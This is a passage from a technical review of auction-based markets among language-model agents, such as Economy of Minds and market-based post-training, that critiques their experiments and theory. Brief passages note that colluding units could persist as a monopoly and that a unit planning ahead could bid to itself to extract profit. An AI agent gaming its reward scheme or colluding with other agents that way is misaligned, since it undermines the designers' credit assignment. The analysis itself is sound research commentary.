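Other studies show when truthful bidding is easier to learn. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that many learners come to bid truthfully if their valuations change at random from round to round and they explore enough at the start. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to whether the bidders' ranking stays the same. If it does, and the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up, the runner-up keeps bidding too low. An auction that sometimes lets the lower bidder win can correct this. Leaving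 out units at random in the bandit test probably had a similar effect.

Rankings within an internal market are probably fairly stable, because the same action is usually best each time the system returns to a state. Aggarwal and colleagues also cite experiments in which bidders trained with Q-learning did learn to bid truthfully in Vickrey auctions, so the outcome also depends on the learning method.

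### Looking one sale ahead

The proof also assumes that each unit considers only the profit from its current transaction. Suppose A and C in the two-step example were the same unit, and the market used the plain Vickrey rule. After preparing the work, the unit could bid 1,000 for its own product. It would pay D's bid of 60 as the buyer and receive 1,000 as the seller, for a gain of 940.

Raising its bid from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change a unit's profit as a buyer, so the unit has a reason to do it only if it plans over both steps. Chang and Kaushik avoided the problem by training every unit on its profit from one transaction at a time. This is easy to arrange when a unit is a small network that only sets bids, but much harder to guarantee when it is a language model that can plan ahead.

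## Does selection by bidding and bankruptcy improve a population of language models?

The units in Economy of Minds are language models, but they cannot plan their bids, because Qi and colleagues fix each unit's bid when it enters the market. Each unit has two prompts, a bid, and a wealth balance. The model uses the trigger prompt to decide whether the unit should act now, and the action prompt contains the instructions for what to do. All units in a population share one frozen model, so the system can improve only by changing its prompts. Economy of Minds follows the general plan of Baum's Hayek machine, except that a language model writes the new units.

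Most units are deliberately incomplete. In the maths test, for example, each unit could write only about 128 tokens at a time and had a single role: planning the next step, carrying it out or checking it. A "complete" agent could attempt the whole problem by itself.

### One step and one generation

Suppose a planner has just acted on a maths problem, after paying 4 for the right to do so. The next step goes like this:

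1. The model runs every unit's trigger prompt on the work so far and answers yes or no. Say it answers yes for an executor that bids 6 and a verifier that bids 5.
2. The higher bid wins, so the executor acts.
3. Under the bucket brigade, the executor pays 6 to the planner, which makes a profit of 2.
4. The executor's action prompt produces the next piece of work, and the triggers run again.

When the task ends, the last unit to act receives the reward. If a unit goes bankrupt during the task, the system deletes it, resets the remaining units to their state before the task and tries again.

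Between tasks, the system charges every unit rent at regular intervals, removes units whose wealth has fallen below zero, and then adds new ones. A language model writes the new units by one of two methods. "Exploitation" makes a slightly altered copy of the richest unit, while "exploration" rewrites the prompt of a bankrupt or very poor unit to correct what went wrong.

Each newcomer starts with a fixed sum, which the published training loop does not deduct from its parent. Baum had made parents pay, to stop established units from profiting at newcomers' expense. Resetting the survivors after a bankruptcy cancels some of these profits, but not those they made on earlier tasks.

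### A newcomer always gets a turn

The system sets a new unit's bid the first time its trigger says yes:

newcomer's bid = highest competing bid + a small random premium

The newcomer therefore wins its first auction, and its bid never changes after that.

Suppose executor A bids 6 and executor B enters with a bid of 6.1. B outbids A whenever both are eligible. If B's work brings in 8, B gains 1.9 each time. If it brings in 5, B loses 1.1 each time and eventually goes bankrupt, and A wins the bidding again.

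The winner among units that become active in the same situations is thus usually the newest one that is still solvent, which may not be the best. Suppose A's work is worth 10 and B's is worth only 7. B still makes a profit when it bids 6.1, so it keeps winning, while A earns nothing and pays rent. Later newcomers will bid 6.2, 6.3 and so on. Once their bids pass 7, a unit no better than B can't survive as the highest bidder, but A may already be bankrupt by then.

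Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, giving all units the same bid, and using Holland's rule, in which each unit bids a fraction of its wealth. They report that the fixed bids worked best in practice but give no scores for the alternatives.

### What the theory guarantees

The main theorem says that this process eventually pushes bids towards true values. Take a situation x that keeps recurring. Let V\*(x) be the expected income of the best unit that could act there, including what the next unit pays it. Let β(x) be the highest bid among the units that go on winning there forever, and ε the largest possible premium. Then, with probability 1,

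V\*(x) − ε ≤ β(x) ≤ V\*(x)

The upper limit holds because a unit that bids more than it earns loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt. For the lower limit, suppose the highest bid is well below V\*(x). Eventually a new unit arrives that is almost as good as the best possible one. It pays less than its work is worth, so its wealth tends to grow, and it has some chance of never going bankrupt. Because such units keep arriving indefinitely, one of them eventually survives.

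The theorem assumes that each unit's income stays statistically the same over time, but part of that income is the next unit's bid, which can change whenever the population does. The theorem also assumes that a near-optimal newcomer always has some chance of appearing, and Baum's random mutations could not provide that chance in practice. Because a unit makes the same bid in every situation that activates it, that bid can at best match an average of those situations' values.

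Bids may also take a very long time to reach the true values. In one run that Qi and colleagues describe in detail, the population went through only eight successive prompt mutations in about 30 tasks. If each new agent raises the top bid by a small premium, bids that start far below the true values will still be far below them after so few additions.

Two further results also depend on conditions. If every auction winner is within δ of the best available choice, a task of H steps loses at most H × δ. A group of colluding units will go bankrupt if every subgroup that could survive loses money in its outside dealings. But a group that breaks even can persist and may form a monopoly.

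### Five tests

Qi and colleagues tested the system on competition mathematics, financial research, scientific research, chip design and a cloud-computing problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first three tests and the cost, where lower is better, for the other two.

| Test | Main result | Mean | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 43.9% | Complete agent 51.9% |
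| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | – | Complete agent 44.3% |
| Finance | 60.0% | 52.5% | Complete agent 45.0%, debate 50.0%, GEA 50.0% |
| Science | 20.0% | 8.5% | GEA 5.0% at best, mean 1.8% |
| Chip design (energy × time) | 39.3 | – | Complete agent 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Cloudcast (transfer cost) | 657 | 673 | OpenEvolve 930, best of 30 attempts 999 |

In the debate method, several incomplete agents discuss the answer. GEA is a group of complete agents that improve by sharing experience. DOSA is a conventional optimiser for chip design, and OpenEvolve uses a language model to improve a program over many rounds.

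**Mathematics.** The population trained on 100 problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels, starting with the easiest. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% with Llama and from 4.2% to 45.1% with Gemma. These are large gains for units that can write so little. But the paper's ablation table labels the 57.0% figure "best", and the mean in that table is eight points below the complete agent. The training curve ends at about 57%, so the mean probably includes weak versions from early in training. It is unclear how many separate runs produced either number.

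The complete agents' scores are official published figures for the two models, so these agents did not have the 100 practice problems. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the market from the effect of training. With Gemma, the market leads by only 0.8 points, and the paper gives 4.12, apparently a standard deviation, next to the market's score.

On the finance tasks, each unit could use only one of four research tools. The population trained on 30 tasks and was tested on 20. Its test score started at 45.0%, fell early in training and finished at 60.0%, or 12 of the 20 tasks. Debate and GEA each solved 10, and the complete agent solved 9. The population's two-task lead over debate and GEA could easily be luck.

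The science test also had 20 tasks. Both the mean and the best score come from checkpoints, which are versions of the population saved during training. Picking the best of many checkpoints by their test scores exaggerates progress. A system with a constant 8.5% chance of solving each task would score 20% or more on about one test in twelve, and the chance of at least one such score in ten independent tests is nearly 60%. The means are a better guide, and they are still higher for the market than for GEA, but 8.5% is fewer than two tasks out of 20.

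The chip-design task was to arrange the calculations of 24 layers of an image-recognition network on a chip to minimise energy multiplied by time. The market's average for this product was half of DOSA's, but a single complete agent with the same language model achieved about 90% of that improvement. The market's biggest gains over DOSA, up to 37.5-fold, came from keeping partial sums in fast memory near the processor. Nobody gave the units this pattern, but engineers already knew it, so the language model may have learned it in training. On at least one layer, the market's result was two and a half times worse than DOSA's.

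On the Cloudcast task, the units rewrote a program to make it copy data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. Qi and colleagues put the original program's cost at about 1,035 and define the reward as the fraction of this cost that the new program saves. The market had its clearest win in the paper on this task, with an average cost of 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for OpenEvolve.

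The market ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but each episode contains many actions. The ten episodes for which Qi and colleagues list the steps averaged about 11 actions each. At that rate, the market took more than 300 actions, not counting the trigger checks, so it probably did not use less computation than OpenEvolve, although OpenEvolve took longer to run. The comparison with the best of 30 attempts by a team that did not evolve is also hard to interpret. Each market episode continued from the last working program. If the 30 attempts each started from the original program, as attempts in such comparisons usually do, they could not build on each other.

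### What the prompts learned

In the Cloudcast run, the evaluator's first prompt told it to request a score whenever there was new code. After several requests showed no improvement, a mutated prompt told it to run quick checks first and request a score only if an improvement looked likely. Similarly, the builder learned to check that the necessary functions were present before running the program, and the implementer learned to reread a file after changing it.

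On science tasks, one executor's prompt grew from four general instructions to eight more specific ones, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. Descendants of this executor took part in nine of the 11 successful training tasks. An early success took ten steps, with repeated checks by a verifier. A later one needed only a planner, an executor and a unit to write the answer, but another late success again took ten steps.

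Qi and colleagues do not claim that any particular instruction caused a particular success. The new instructions are sensible, but a language model could probably have written many of them after reading a record of the failures, without auctions or payments.

### Which ingredient matters?

The finance test offers the best evidence on this, because Qi and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time:

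| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation (copying rich units) | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration (repairing failed units) | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one task out of 20. Removing exploitation lowered it by 19 points, and removing exploration lowered it by 26.5. Both of those versions averaged well below the 45.0% that the population scored before any training, presumably because bankruptcies removed useful units faster than good replacements arrived.

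By this measure, rewriting prompts mattered far more than auctions. The most important step was repairing failed units by having a language model diagnose the mistake and change the instructions, which ordinary prompt optimisation methods also do.

On MATH, Qi and colleagues changed the amounts of money instead of removing parts. Multiplying the rent by ten, cutting rewards to a fifth or quadrupling them each lowered the mean score by two to five points and the best score by at least ten, compared with the complete agent. Training on the hardest problems first also lowered the score by about ten points, so the lead on MATH depended on both the amounts of money and the order of the training problems.

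According to John, the ablations suggest that the system's organisation, and not just the number of agents, contributed to the gains. That seems right, but "organisation" covers both the market and the rewriting of prompts. To separate their effects, an experiment would need to keep the same prompt writer and number of new units, but choose which prompts to copy or repair by a simpler rule, such as how often each unit took part in a successful task. If selection by wealth produced better populations than selection by this rule, the payments would explain the difference.

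The fixed bids limit what the market can contribute. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, in which bidders learn their prices, objects that the units in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors" because they do not adjust their participation to increase their profits. A unit in Economy of Minds can gain or lose money but cannot respond to either. Prices carry information only through which units survive, so the system is closer to an evolutionary algorithm with wealth as the fitness measure than to an economy of traders.

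### Bankruptcy without a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of bankruptcy without auctions or trade. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money, received 100 for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one, so it had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

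Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| How the population changed | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers, bankruptcy | 37% | 94% |
| Random removal and copying | 38% | 67% |
| Charges for each token written, bankruptcy | 37% | 10% |

Bankruptcy clearly helped, since the final gap between 94% and 67% was statistically significant. But random replacement produced a rise about half as large. Although that rise was not significant by itself, it suggests that a language model may improve a short prompt just by rewording it several times. Economy of Minds did not test random replacement, so some of its gains could also have come from rewording.

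In the third condition, agents were charged for every token but not for wrong answers. The surviving prompts told the agents to answer without showing their reasoning, and accuracy fell sharply. Nobody had told the agents or the prompt writer about the charges. Selection by bankruptcy therefore improves only what the payments reward, and it can damage other abilities that depend on the same behaviour. Economy of Minds avoids this problem by paying for the result of the task.

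### Why the generalist did not take over

Qi and colleagues tested whether a unit that could do everything would win every auction and turn the market back into a single agent. For the finance tasks, they added a generalist with access to all four tools. It multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th training tasks, but the number of generalists soon fell back to one and stayed there. The specialists in company filings and those in web searches grew to between five and eight units each.

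Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts evolved. The filings specialist learned to check details such as the exact company, document type and financial year. The generalist accumulated broad advice about breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping definitions consistent. It became more careful, but not especially good at any one step.

The rules of the market may also have contributed. The generalist's prompt allowed only one tool call per turn, so it couldn't use its many tools to complete a whole task in one purchase. It also had one bid for every kind of work. Suppose a web search is worth 5 and writing the final answer is worth 20. With a bid of 12, the generalist would lose 7 on every search it won, and it would be outbid on the final step by any specialist that bid 13. Each specialist can have a bid that suits its job. A generalist that could change its bid from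 step to step might have done much better.

The test also measured how many units of each kind survived, not how well they worked. It shows that this market kept its specialists, but not that keeping them led to better answers than a well-trained generalist would give.

### The cost of a crowd

Qi and colleagues don't report how many tokens any of the five tests used. They say each experiment needed at most one H200, a powerful Nvidia processor, for models they ran themselves, but this doesn't cover the commercial models that several tests used over the internet. The triggers could use many tokens. One successful science task took only three actions, but the population had 14 units, so the model may have had to answer up to 42 trigger questions as well. Repeating tasks after bankruptcies uses more tokens during training.

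The populations had only 10 to 17 units, according to John. Larger ones would need more trigger questions at every step. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

Comparisons need to account for computation because a single model can also improve by using more of it. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, propose comparing a group with as many independent agents as can run on the same number of tokens. The group should first beat a single agent, then a majority vote among the independent agents. In the hardest test, the group must answer more questions correctly than the independent agents do when a question counts as correct if any one of them gets it right. No method of choosing among their answers could exceed that score.

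He and colleagues found that when all the agents had the same information, existing group methods did not beat a vote that used as much compute. When each agent held different facts and shared them, groups using a model with 27 billion parameters passed even the hardest test, by about a third. The finance tasks partly resemble the second case, because each unit has only one tool. MATH is closer to the first, because the text of each problem contains everything needed to solve it. The natural comparison for the market on MATH is a vote among complete answers from the same Llama model, with as many answers as the market's token count allows.

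## Does market credit help when the models' weights are trained?

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), which shares several authors with Economy of Minds, describes a system that trains the models' weights instead of rewriting their prompts. The paper calls this market-based post-training, where post-training means further training of a model that already has general abilities. Three language models share a task, and an auction before each turn decides which of them acts. The winning bids also determine how the models divide the reward, and each model uses its share to adjust its own weights.

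### Bids as shares of income

Here a bid is the fraction of its income that a unit will pass back, if it wins, to the unit that acted before it. In most of the earlier markets, a bid was an amount of money. The highest bid wins, with ties broken at random, and if every unit bids zero, none acts.

When the episode ends, the program works backwards through the turns. If rₜ is the reward at turn t and bₜ the winning bid, then

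vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁ × vₜ₊₁

creditₜ = (1 − bₜ) × vₜ

The value vₜ is the unit's immediate reward for that turn plus the share that the next winner passes back to it. The unit's credit is vₜ minus the share that the unit itself pays.

Suppose three units win with bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the last turn earns a reward of 10:

| Turn | Winning bid | Value | Share passed back | Credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
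| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The first unit has nobody to pay, so the system discards its 0.8. The credits and the discarded amount add up to 10.

Each unit then updates its weights with REINFORCE, which here compares each action's credit with the unit's average for that batch of episodes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same formula for v, but with a constant discount factor in place of the bids. The bids therefore act as discount factors that change from turn to turn. The prompts in the experiments allow only five bids, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, so a reward ten turns later counts for at most 11% of its value, compared with 60% under a constant discount factor of 0.95.

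In one research task, the units had to find out where the film *Legend of the Lost* was shot. They took six turns, each won with a bid of 0.8, and earned a reward of 1 for the correct answer, Libya. By the formulas, the unit that gave the answer kept 0.2 for that turn, the unit that made the first search kept 0.07, and the system discarded 0.26.

The rule is a version of the bucket brigade in which a high bid doesn't risk a loss. Each unit bids a share of its income, so a unit that bids 80% owes nothing if it earns nothing. Its bid therefore doesn't estimate the value of the current state.

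### Learning when to bid

To train the bids, the system replays parts of an episode with a different unit in charge:

1. It picks a contested turn, meaning one in which the runner-up bid more than zero.
2. It restores the task to that point in a copy and asks the winner for a new bid, up to three times, until the bid falls below the runner-up's.
3. The runner-up acts, and the episode continues to its end.
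4. The system adds up the rewards from that turn onwards in both versions. It then trains the original winner to prefer the bid that led to the higher total. If the totals are equal, it discards the pair.

If the model gives probability p to the better bid and q to the worse one, the loss is

−ln(p / (p + q))

Training reduces this loss by raising p relative to q. These probabilities cover the unit's one-sentence reason as well as the number. After every four rounds of training on actions, the system does one round on bids.

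For example, at the eighth decision in a Minecraft episode, the crafting unit bid 0.4 and the wood-gathering unit bid 0.2. To test this decision, the system would have to sample a bid of 0 from the crafting unit, let the wood-gathering unit act, and continue the episode from there. If the original episode earned more than this alternative, the crafting unit would become more likely to bid 0.4 in similar situations.

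A unit that always bids zero gets no training on its bids, because the comparison includes only winners' bids. It can start winning turns only if the others lower their bids or other training happens to change its own. The method also needs a task that the system can restore and replay. Xu and colleagues say that extending it to irreversible real-world actions is an open problem.

### A market without the profit motive

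The replays score bids by the team's total reward rather than by each unit's own earnings. A unit therefore learns to bid high when the team does better with it in charge, even though it then keeps only a fifth of the income. A unit trained to maximise its own earnings would bid lower to keep a larger share.

The updates to actions do use each unit's own credit. But a unit fixes its share before it acts, so it can raise its credit only by raising the value it divides with earlier units. Each action gets credit only from its own turn, so a unit doesn't learn to set up profitable later turns for itself. Unlike the units of Qi and colleagues, these have no wealth and cannot go bankrupt. The system therefore resembles a market more in how it divides credit than in its incentives. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* takes the opposite approach and trains only the bidders, which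 seek their own profit.

The replays also don't train how much credit a unit passes back. If the runner-up bids 0.2, a unit takes charge whether it bids 0.4 or 0.8, and the team reward is the same, but the previous unit receives twice as much credit when the bid is 0.8. The shares could still be useful if a unit bids high because the current state suits its skills, since more credit then goes to the unit that prepared that state.

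### Crafting, navigation and research

Xu and colleagues compared the market with a single model, which they trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0.95, on three tasks:

- **Crafting.** In the game Minecraft, the player starts with nothing and has 120 decisions in which to make an iron pickaxe. The Logger gathers wood, the Miner digs for stone and ore, and the Smith crafts and smelts. Each unit is a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Rewards for twelve kinds of progress, such as mining a log or building a furnace, add up to a maximum of 140.
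- **Navigation.** A simulated robot follows written directions through a house. The Turner, Mover and Stopper are copies of NaVILA-8B. The reward is the number of metres by which the robot gets closer to its goal, plus 2.5 for stopping within 3 metres of it.
- **Research.** The Searcher looks for documents, the Opener opens them and the Finder looks for text on a page. All three are copies of a small Gemma 4 model, and any of them can give the final answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one nothing.

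Every model first learned from demonstrations. The single model trained on all of them, and each specialist on those for its own role. These are the results on new worlds, routes and questions, each attempted three times, with standard errors:

| Task | Test cases | Single model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, reward | 32 worlds | 20.3 ± 4.1 | 41.5 ± 5.9 |
| Navigation, reward | 88 routes | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 1.23 ± 0.18 |
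| Research, correct answers | 50 questions | 9.0% ± 2.1 | 21.0% ± 4.1 |

The market's scores are more than twice as high, but still low. In crafting, the steps before the first wooden pickaxe are worth 20 points, and the steps up to three blocks of cobblestone are worth 40. The single model's average therefore corresponds to having no pickaxe, and the market's to having a wooden one and some stone. In the navigation task, one successful route scored 7.60, far above either average.

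The test sets are small, but the gaps are about three times their standard errors, so a lucky choice of test cases probably doesn't explain them. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because the standard errors don't cover it and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained each of their methods three times on tasks involving several apps, and for one method the standard deviation between runs was 7.4 percentage points. Such variation is unlikely to explain a consistent advantage on three tasks, but it makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

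### Who acts, and how well

The units divided the work differently after reinforcement learning. Near the end of a crafting episode, when the player usually needs stone and iron, the Logger's share of turns fell from about 80% to 45%, while the Miner's rose from 10% to 40% and the Smith's from 10% to 15%.

To separate coordination from skill, Xu and colleagues kept the trained action policies and changed only the method for choosing which unit acts. Taking turns gave an average crafting reward of 23.8, and two existing methods for coordinating language models, AgentNet and Graph-of-Agents, gave 20.9 and 25.4. The auction gave 41.5, but only its bids had been trained on this task with these units. The result therefore favours learned coordination over coordination without task-specific training, but it doesn't compare an auction with another learned method.

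They also combined bids and actions from before and after reinforcement learning:

| Bids | Actions | Crafting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | 15.4 ± 4.1 |
| After | Before | 21.5 ± 4.7 |
| Before | After | 27.2 ± 4.8 |
| After | After | 41.5 ± 5.9 |

Better bids alone added about 6 points, better actions alone about 12, and both together 26, which is about 8 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 8 points are smaller than the uncertainty in the four averages, so they could be chance. If they are real, they suggest that the two skills reinforce each other, as would happen if choosing the right unit matters more when each unit is competent.

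### Two ablations

Two other versions of the crafting system tested the market's rules during training. In one, the auction still chose which unit acted, but random numbers between 0 and 1 replaced the bids in the credit formulas. In the other, the units took turns in rotation and learned from rewards with a discount factor of 0.95. With the same amount of training computation, the full market reached a reward of about 42, compared with 31 for random credit and 15 for rotation.

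The difference between 42 and 31 is the most direct evidence that learned bids improve credit assignment. However, random shares average 0.5, while the seven winning bids that Xu and colleagues list for one crafting episode average 0.69, so random credit probably passed less value back. It also added noise to every update. A constant share of about 0.7 would be a fairer comparison. If it did as well as the bids, the system would need only a suitable discount factor, not a market, to assign credit.

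Rotation is a much weaker baseline. Each unit may give only certain kinds of instruction, so the Smith has to craft, equip or smelt something every third turn, even when the player has no materials. This wastes many of the 120 decisions. The version without bidding also used a different credit rule, so its low score doesn't show how much each change contributed.

One comparison suggests that the market improved the units' actions. Units trained in the market scored 23.8 when they later had to act in rotation, while units trained in rotation scored about 15. But credit may not be the reason, since the auction also gave the units practice in situations where they could be useful.

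### Is one model a fair opponent?

Xu and colleagues gave the market and the single model the same amount of training computation, which most earlier studies of internal markets did not do. They counted everything the market used, including all the bids and replays. The single model takes less computation to run, so it could use the difference for more practice.

The comparison did not control for model size or computation. In crafting, the market had three separate models with 4 billion parameters each, 12 billion in total, while the baseline was one model with 4 billion. The market also used more computation at test time. For each crafting decision, it could write up to 608 tokens (96 for each of three bids and 320 for the action), while the single model could write up to 320.

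Giving each role its own weights can help even without payments. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams of language models on maths and programming problems and gave every member the same reward. Teams with separate weights for each role learned faster than teams with shared weights, and usually reached a higher peak. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that searches and one that writes answers. Shared weights did slightly better early in training, but separate weights then overtook them.

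Dividing a task into roles can also produce large gains without an auction. In *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a single trained model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 11% of route-planning puzzles, while two roles trained together solved 96% with shared weights and 97% with separate ones. The roles took turns in a fixed order and received ordinary rewards. This comparison was also uneven, because one role learned to write search programs and the single model had no such role. But roles trained separately and then combined solved only 16%, so most of the gain depended on learning to work together.

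The single model's training settings are another weakness. Xu and colleagues list one learning rate and one discount factor for each task and don't report searching for better values. The discount can matter a lot. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a method with a discount factor of 0.95 completed 57% of tasks with the largest model, while a simpler method that learned only from final success completed 75%. They traced the shortfall to the discount and found that removing it improved results at all three model sizes.

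On the crafting task, a lower discount factor might instead have helped the single model. The single model and the rotation version both used 0.95 and did worse than the two versions in which value faded faster. Because the game rewards each stage of progress, an action's effect often shows within a few turns, and later rewards may mostly add noise. Faster discounting is a less likely explanation for the results on the research task, where the only reward comes at the end.

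To isolate the market's contribution, an experiment should keep the three models, their roles and their demonstrations, but replace the auction with a central router, a model that chooses the next unit and learns from the same replays. Rewards would pass back with a constant discount factor, tuned for each task. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) already trains such a router, a central "puppeteer" that chooses among agents. If the router did as well as the auction, specialised models and a trained choice of which one acts would explain the gains. If the auction did better, testing bidding and bid-based credit separately would show which was responsible.

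An easier check would be to put copies of the trained single model into all three roles. Zeng and colleagues did this with their teams, and the copies matched or beat two of the three kinds of team that had trained together. The copies did worse than the third kind, in which one model checked another's answers and sent unfinished ones back.

### New tasks, more copies and missing units

Xu and colleagues next tested whether the trained units could learn new crafting tasks. They trained both systems further to make torches and stone bricks. After the same amount of additional computation, the market's rewards were about 35 and 38, against 17 and 19 for the single model. But the market had already been about twice as good on the iron pickaxe and remained about twice as good on the new tasks, so the results don't show that it transfers its skills better. In the transfer tests by Chang and colleagues,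 by contrast, the market and its rivals had learned the original tasks about equally fast.

Adding copies of the same three units also improved the results without further training. With 12 units instead of three, the share of worlds in which at least one of three attempts produced a stone pickaxe rose from 69% to 94%, and the share for a furnace rose from 66% to 91%. The copies had no new skills, but each draws its own bid, so one bad draw is less likely to keep the right kind of unit from acting. The larger group also has to generate 12 bids per decision. Xu and colleagues did not test whether a single model would gain as much from the same extra computation, for example by making more attempts.

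Copies helped again when units were missing. When each unit had a 90% chance of being unavailable, 12 units earned about 33, while three earned 19. If absences are independent from turn to turn, a group of three has the specialist it needs on only 10% of turns, while a group with four copies of each specialist has at least one of the copies it needs on 34%. Spare copies would give the same protection under a central router, as long as the router kept working.

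## What happens when the bidders pursue profit?

Units in Economy of Minds never change their bids, and Xu and colleagues trained bids to raise the team's reward. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, which a Google DeepMind team published in October 2026, tests a market whose units learn to bid for their own profit.

Each unit combines a frozen language model, which does the work, with a small neural network, which bids. Only the network learns. The winner of an auction buys the current state of the task, works on it and sells the result in the next auction, as in the Hayek machine. Its profit is

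profit = income from the next auction + any final reward − inference cost − price paid

The inference cost is what the unit spends to run its language model. If prices are so low that a unit sells its work for less than this cost, it would do better to stay out of the market.

### Competition without clones

Chang and Kaushik's proof requires at least two copies of every unit. Exact copies compete away all their profit, so a self-interested owner has no reason to join such a market.

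The DeepMind researchers therefore studied imperfect competition, in which several units can do the same job but differ in cost or quality. The best unit can then outbid its rivals and still make a profit.

### How a lone buyer breaks the chain

The first test used a simulated translation market without language models. Each unit translated from one particular language into another, and a text that reached its target language earned $1. Translating French directly into English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents. The cheapest route from French to Korean went through Spanish and English and cost 4 cents in total.

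With one translator for each pair of languages, the first-price market collapsed:

1. Only one translator can use a Spanish text. It has no rivals, so it learns to bid almost nothing.
2. The French-to-Spanish translator spends 1 cent on each text and sells it for almost nothing, so it goes bankrupt.
3. German texts have two possible buyers, but for any given task only one of them leads to the right language. That buyer also bids close to zero, and the English-to-German translator goes bankrupt too.
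4. English texts now have one bidder fewer. On some tasks this leaves a single useful buyer, whose bids also fall towards zero, so the translators that supply English texts lose their income.

Every translation costs something, so the failures eventually spread to every route. Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony.

The three-unit market of A, B and C also had a single buyer at each stage, but its units bid by a fixed rule, so none could take advantage of this.

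Vickrey auctions were not a good solution. With only one bidder, the second-highest bid is zero, so the credit-conserving rule paid the seller nothing. Under the plain Vickrey rule, the system had to add 88 cents of its own money to one sale of Spanish text.

The researchers solved the problem by adding competing translators, whose costs were up to 50% above or below the standard cost for each pair. The market worked under two of the four bidding methods they tried when each pair had two translators, and under all four methods when each pair had four.

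### Learning how much to shade

In the first-price market, a unit has to estimate what a state is worth to it and decide how far below that value to bid:

bid = ξ × estimated value

The shading factor ξ lies between 0 and 1. The most successful bidding method, mirror descent, learns the two numbers separately. It corrects the estimated value using what the unit actually earns after a win, and adjusts ξ according to whether the unit won:

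after a win: ξ ← ξ × e^(−η)

after a loss: ξ ← ξ × e^(η)

The step size η is larger when the unit's estimate of the value is less certain. In practice, the network moves only part of the way to the new ξ each time.

Suppose a state is worth 10 cents to a unit that has been winning with bids of 7 cents. A rival then starts bidding 8. If η is 0.1, the unit raises its bid to 7.7 after its first loss and to 8.5 after its second, which is enough to win. It lowers its bid after winning, so it ends up bidding close to 8.

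The researchers also tried PPO, which Chang and Kaushik had used. PPO makes a bid more likely if its profit beats the unit's recent average, which in this example is 3 cents. If the unit raises its bid to 7.5 cents, it loses the auction and earns nothing. This is below average, so PPO makes that bid less likely, although the unit should bid even more. If it bids 8.5 cents, it wins but earns only 1.5 cents, which is also below average. The unit therefore keeps bidding too low as competition increases. The average falls slowly because each new result has a weight of only 1%, so it would take about 70 losses in a row to halve it.

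The other two methods estimate the lowest bid that would win. Thompson sampling bids a random amount around this estimate, so it loses half the time even when the estimate is perfect. The "Bayes-optimal" method picks the bid with the highest expected profit. If a low bid loses as expected, its estimate becomes more certain, and it may stop testing higher bids. Both methods did poorly with only two translators per pair, because the better translator lost too often.

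### How much value does shading waste?

In a single auction, shading does harm only if it changes the winner. Suppose a job is worth 10 to a strong unit, which bids 6, and 7 to a weak unit, which bids 6.5. The weak unit wins, and the system gets a value of 7 instead of 10. If both had shaded their bids by the same percentage, the strong unit would have won.

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) studied how much value can be lost when bidders pursue profit. An earlier theorem guarantees that a first-price auction at equilibrium achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. If the bidders' valuations are statistically independent, the guarantee rises to 86.5%.

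Trivedi and colleagues proved that close competition also improves the guarantee. If at least two bidders always value the job at a fraction α or more of the average top valuation, the auction achieves at least

1 − 1/e + α/e

For α = 0.5, this is 82%. Competition between the two keeps the winning bid above half the average top valuation, so the winner's valuation is above that level too. The old guarantee of 63% then applies to the other half, which gives 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.82.

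The improvement depends on how reliable the competition is. Suppose the strongest few models all reach 90% of the average top valuation, but only on 90% of prompts. The guarantee stays at 63% with two such models, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with 16.

Actual losses were much smaller in simulations with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts. A model's valuation was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a charge for its size. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and 98.8% when the researchers searched for a bad equilibrium. Always using the best single model achieved 78.1%, and using the best model for each of 20 groups of prompts achieved 89.4%.

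Smaller markets lost more when one model had no close rival. These are the results for four groups of four models, again at a bad equilibrium:

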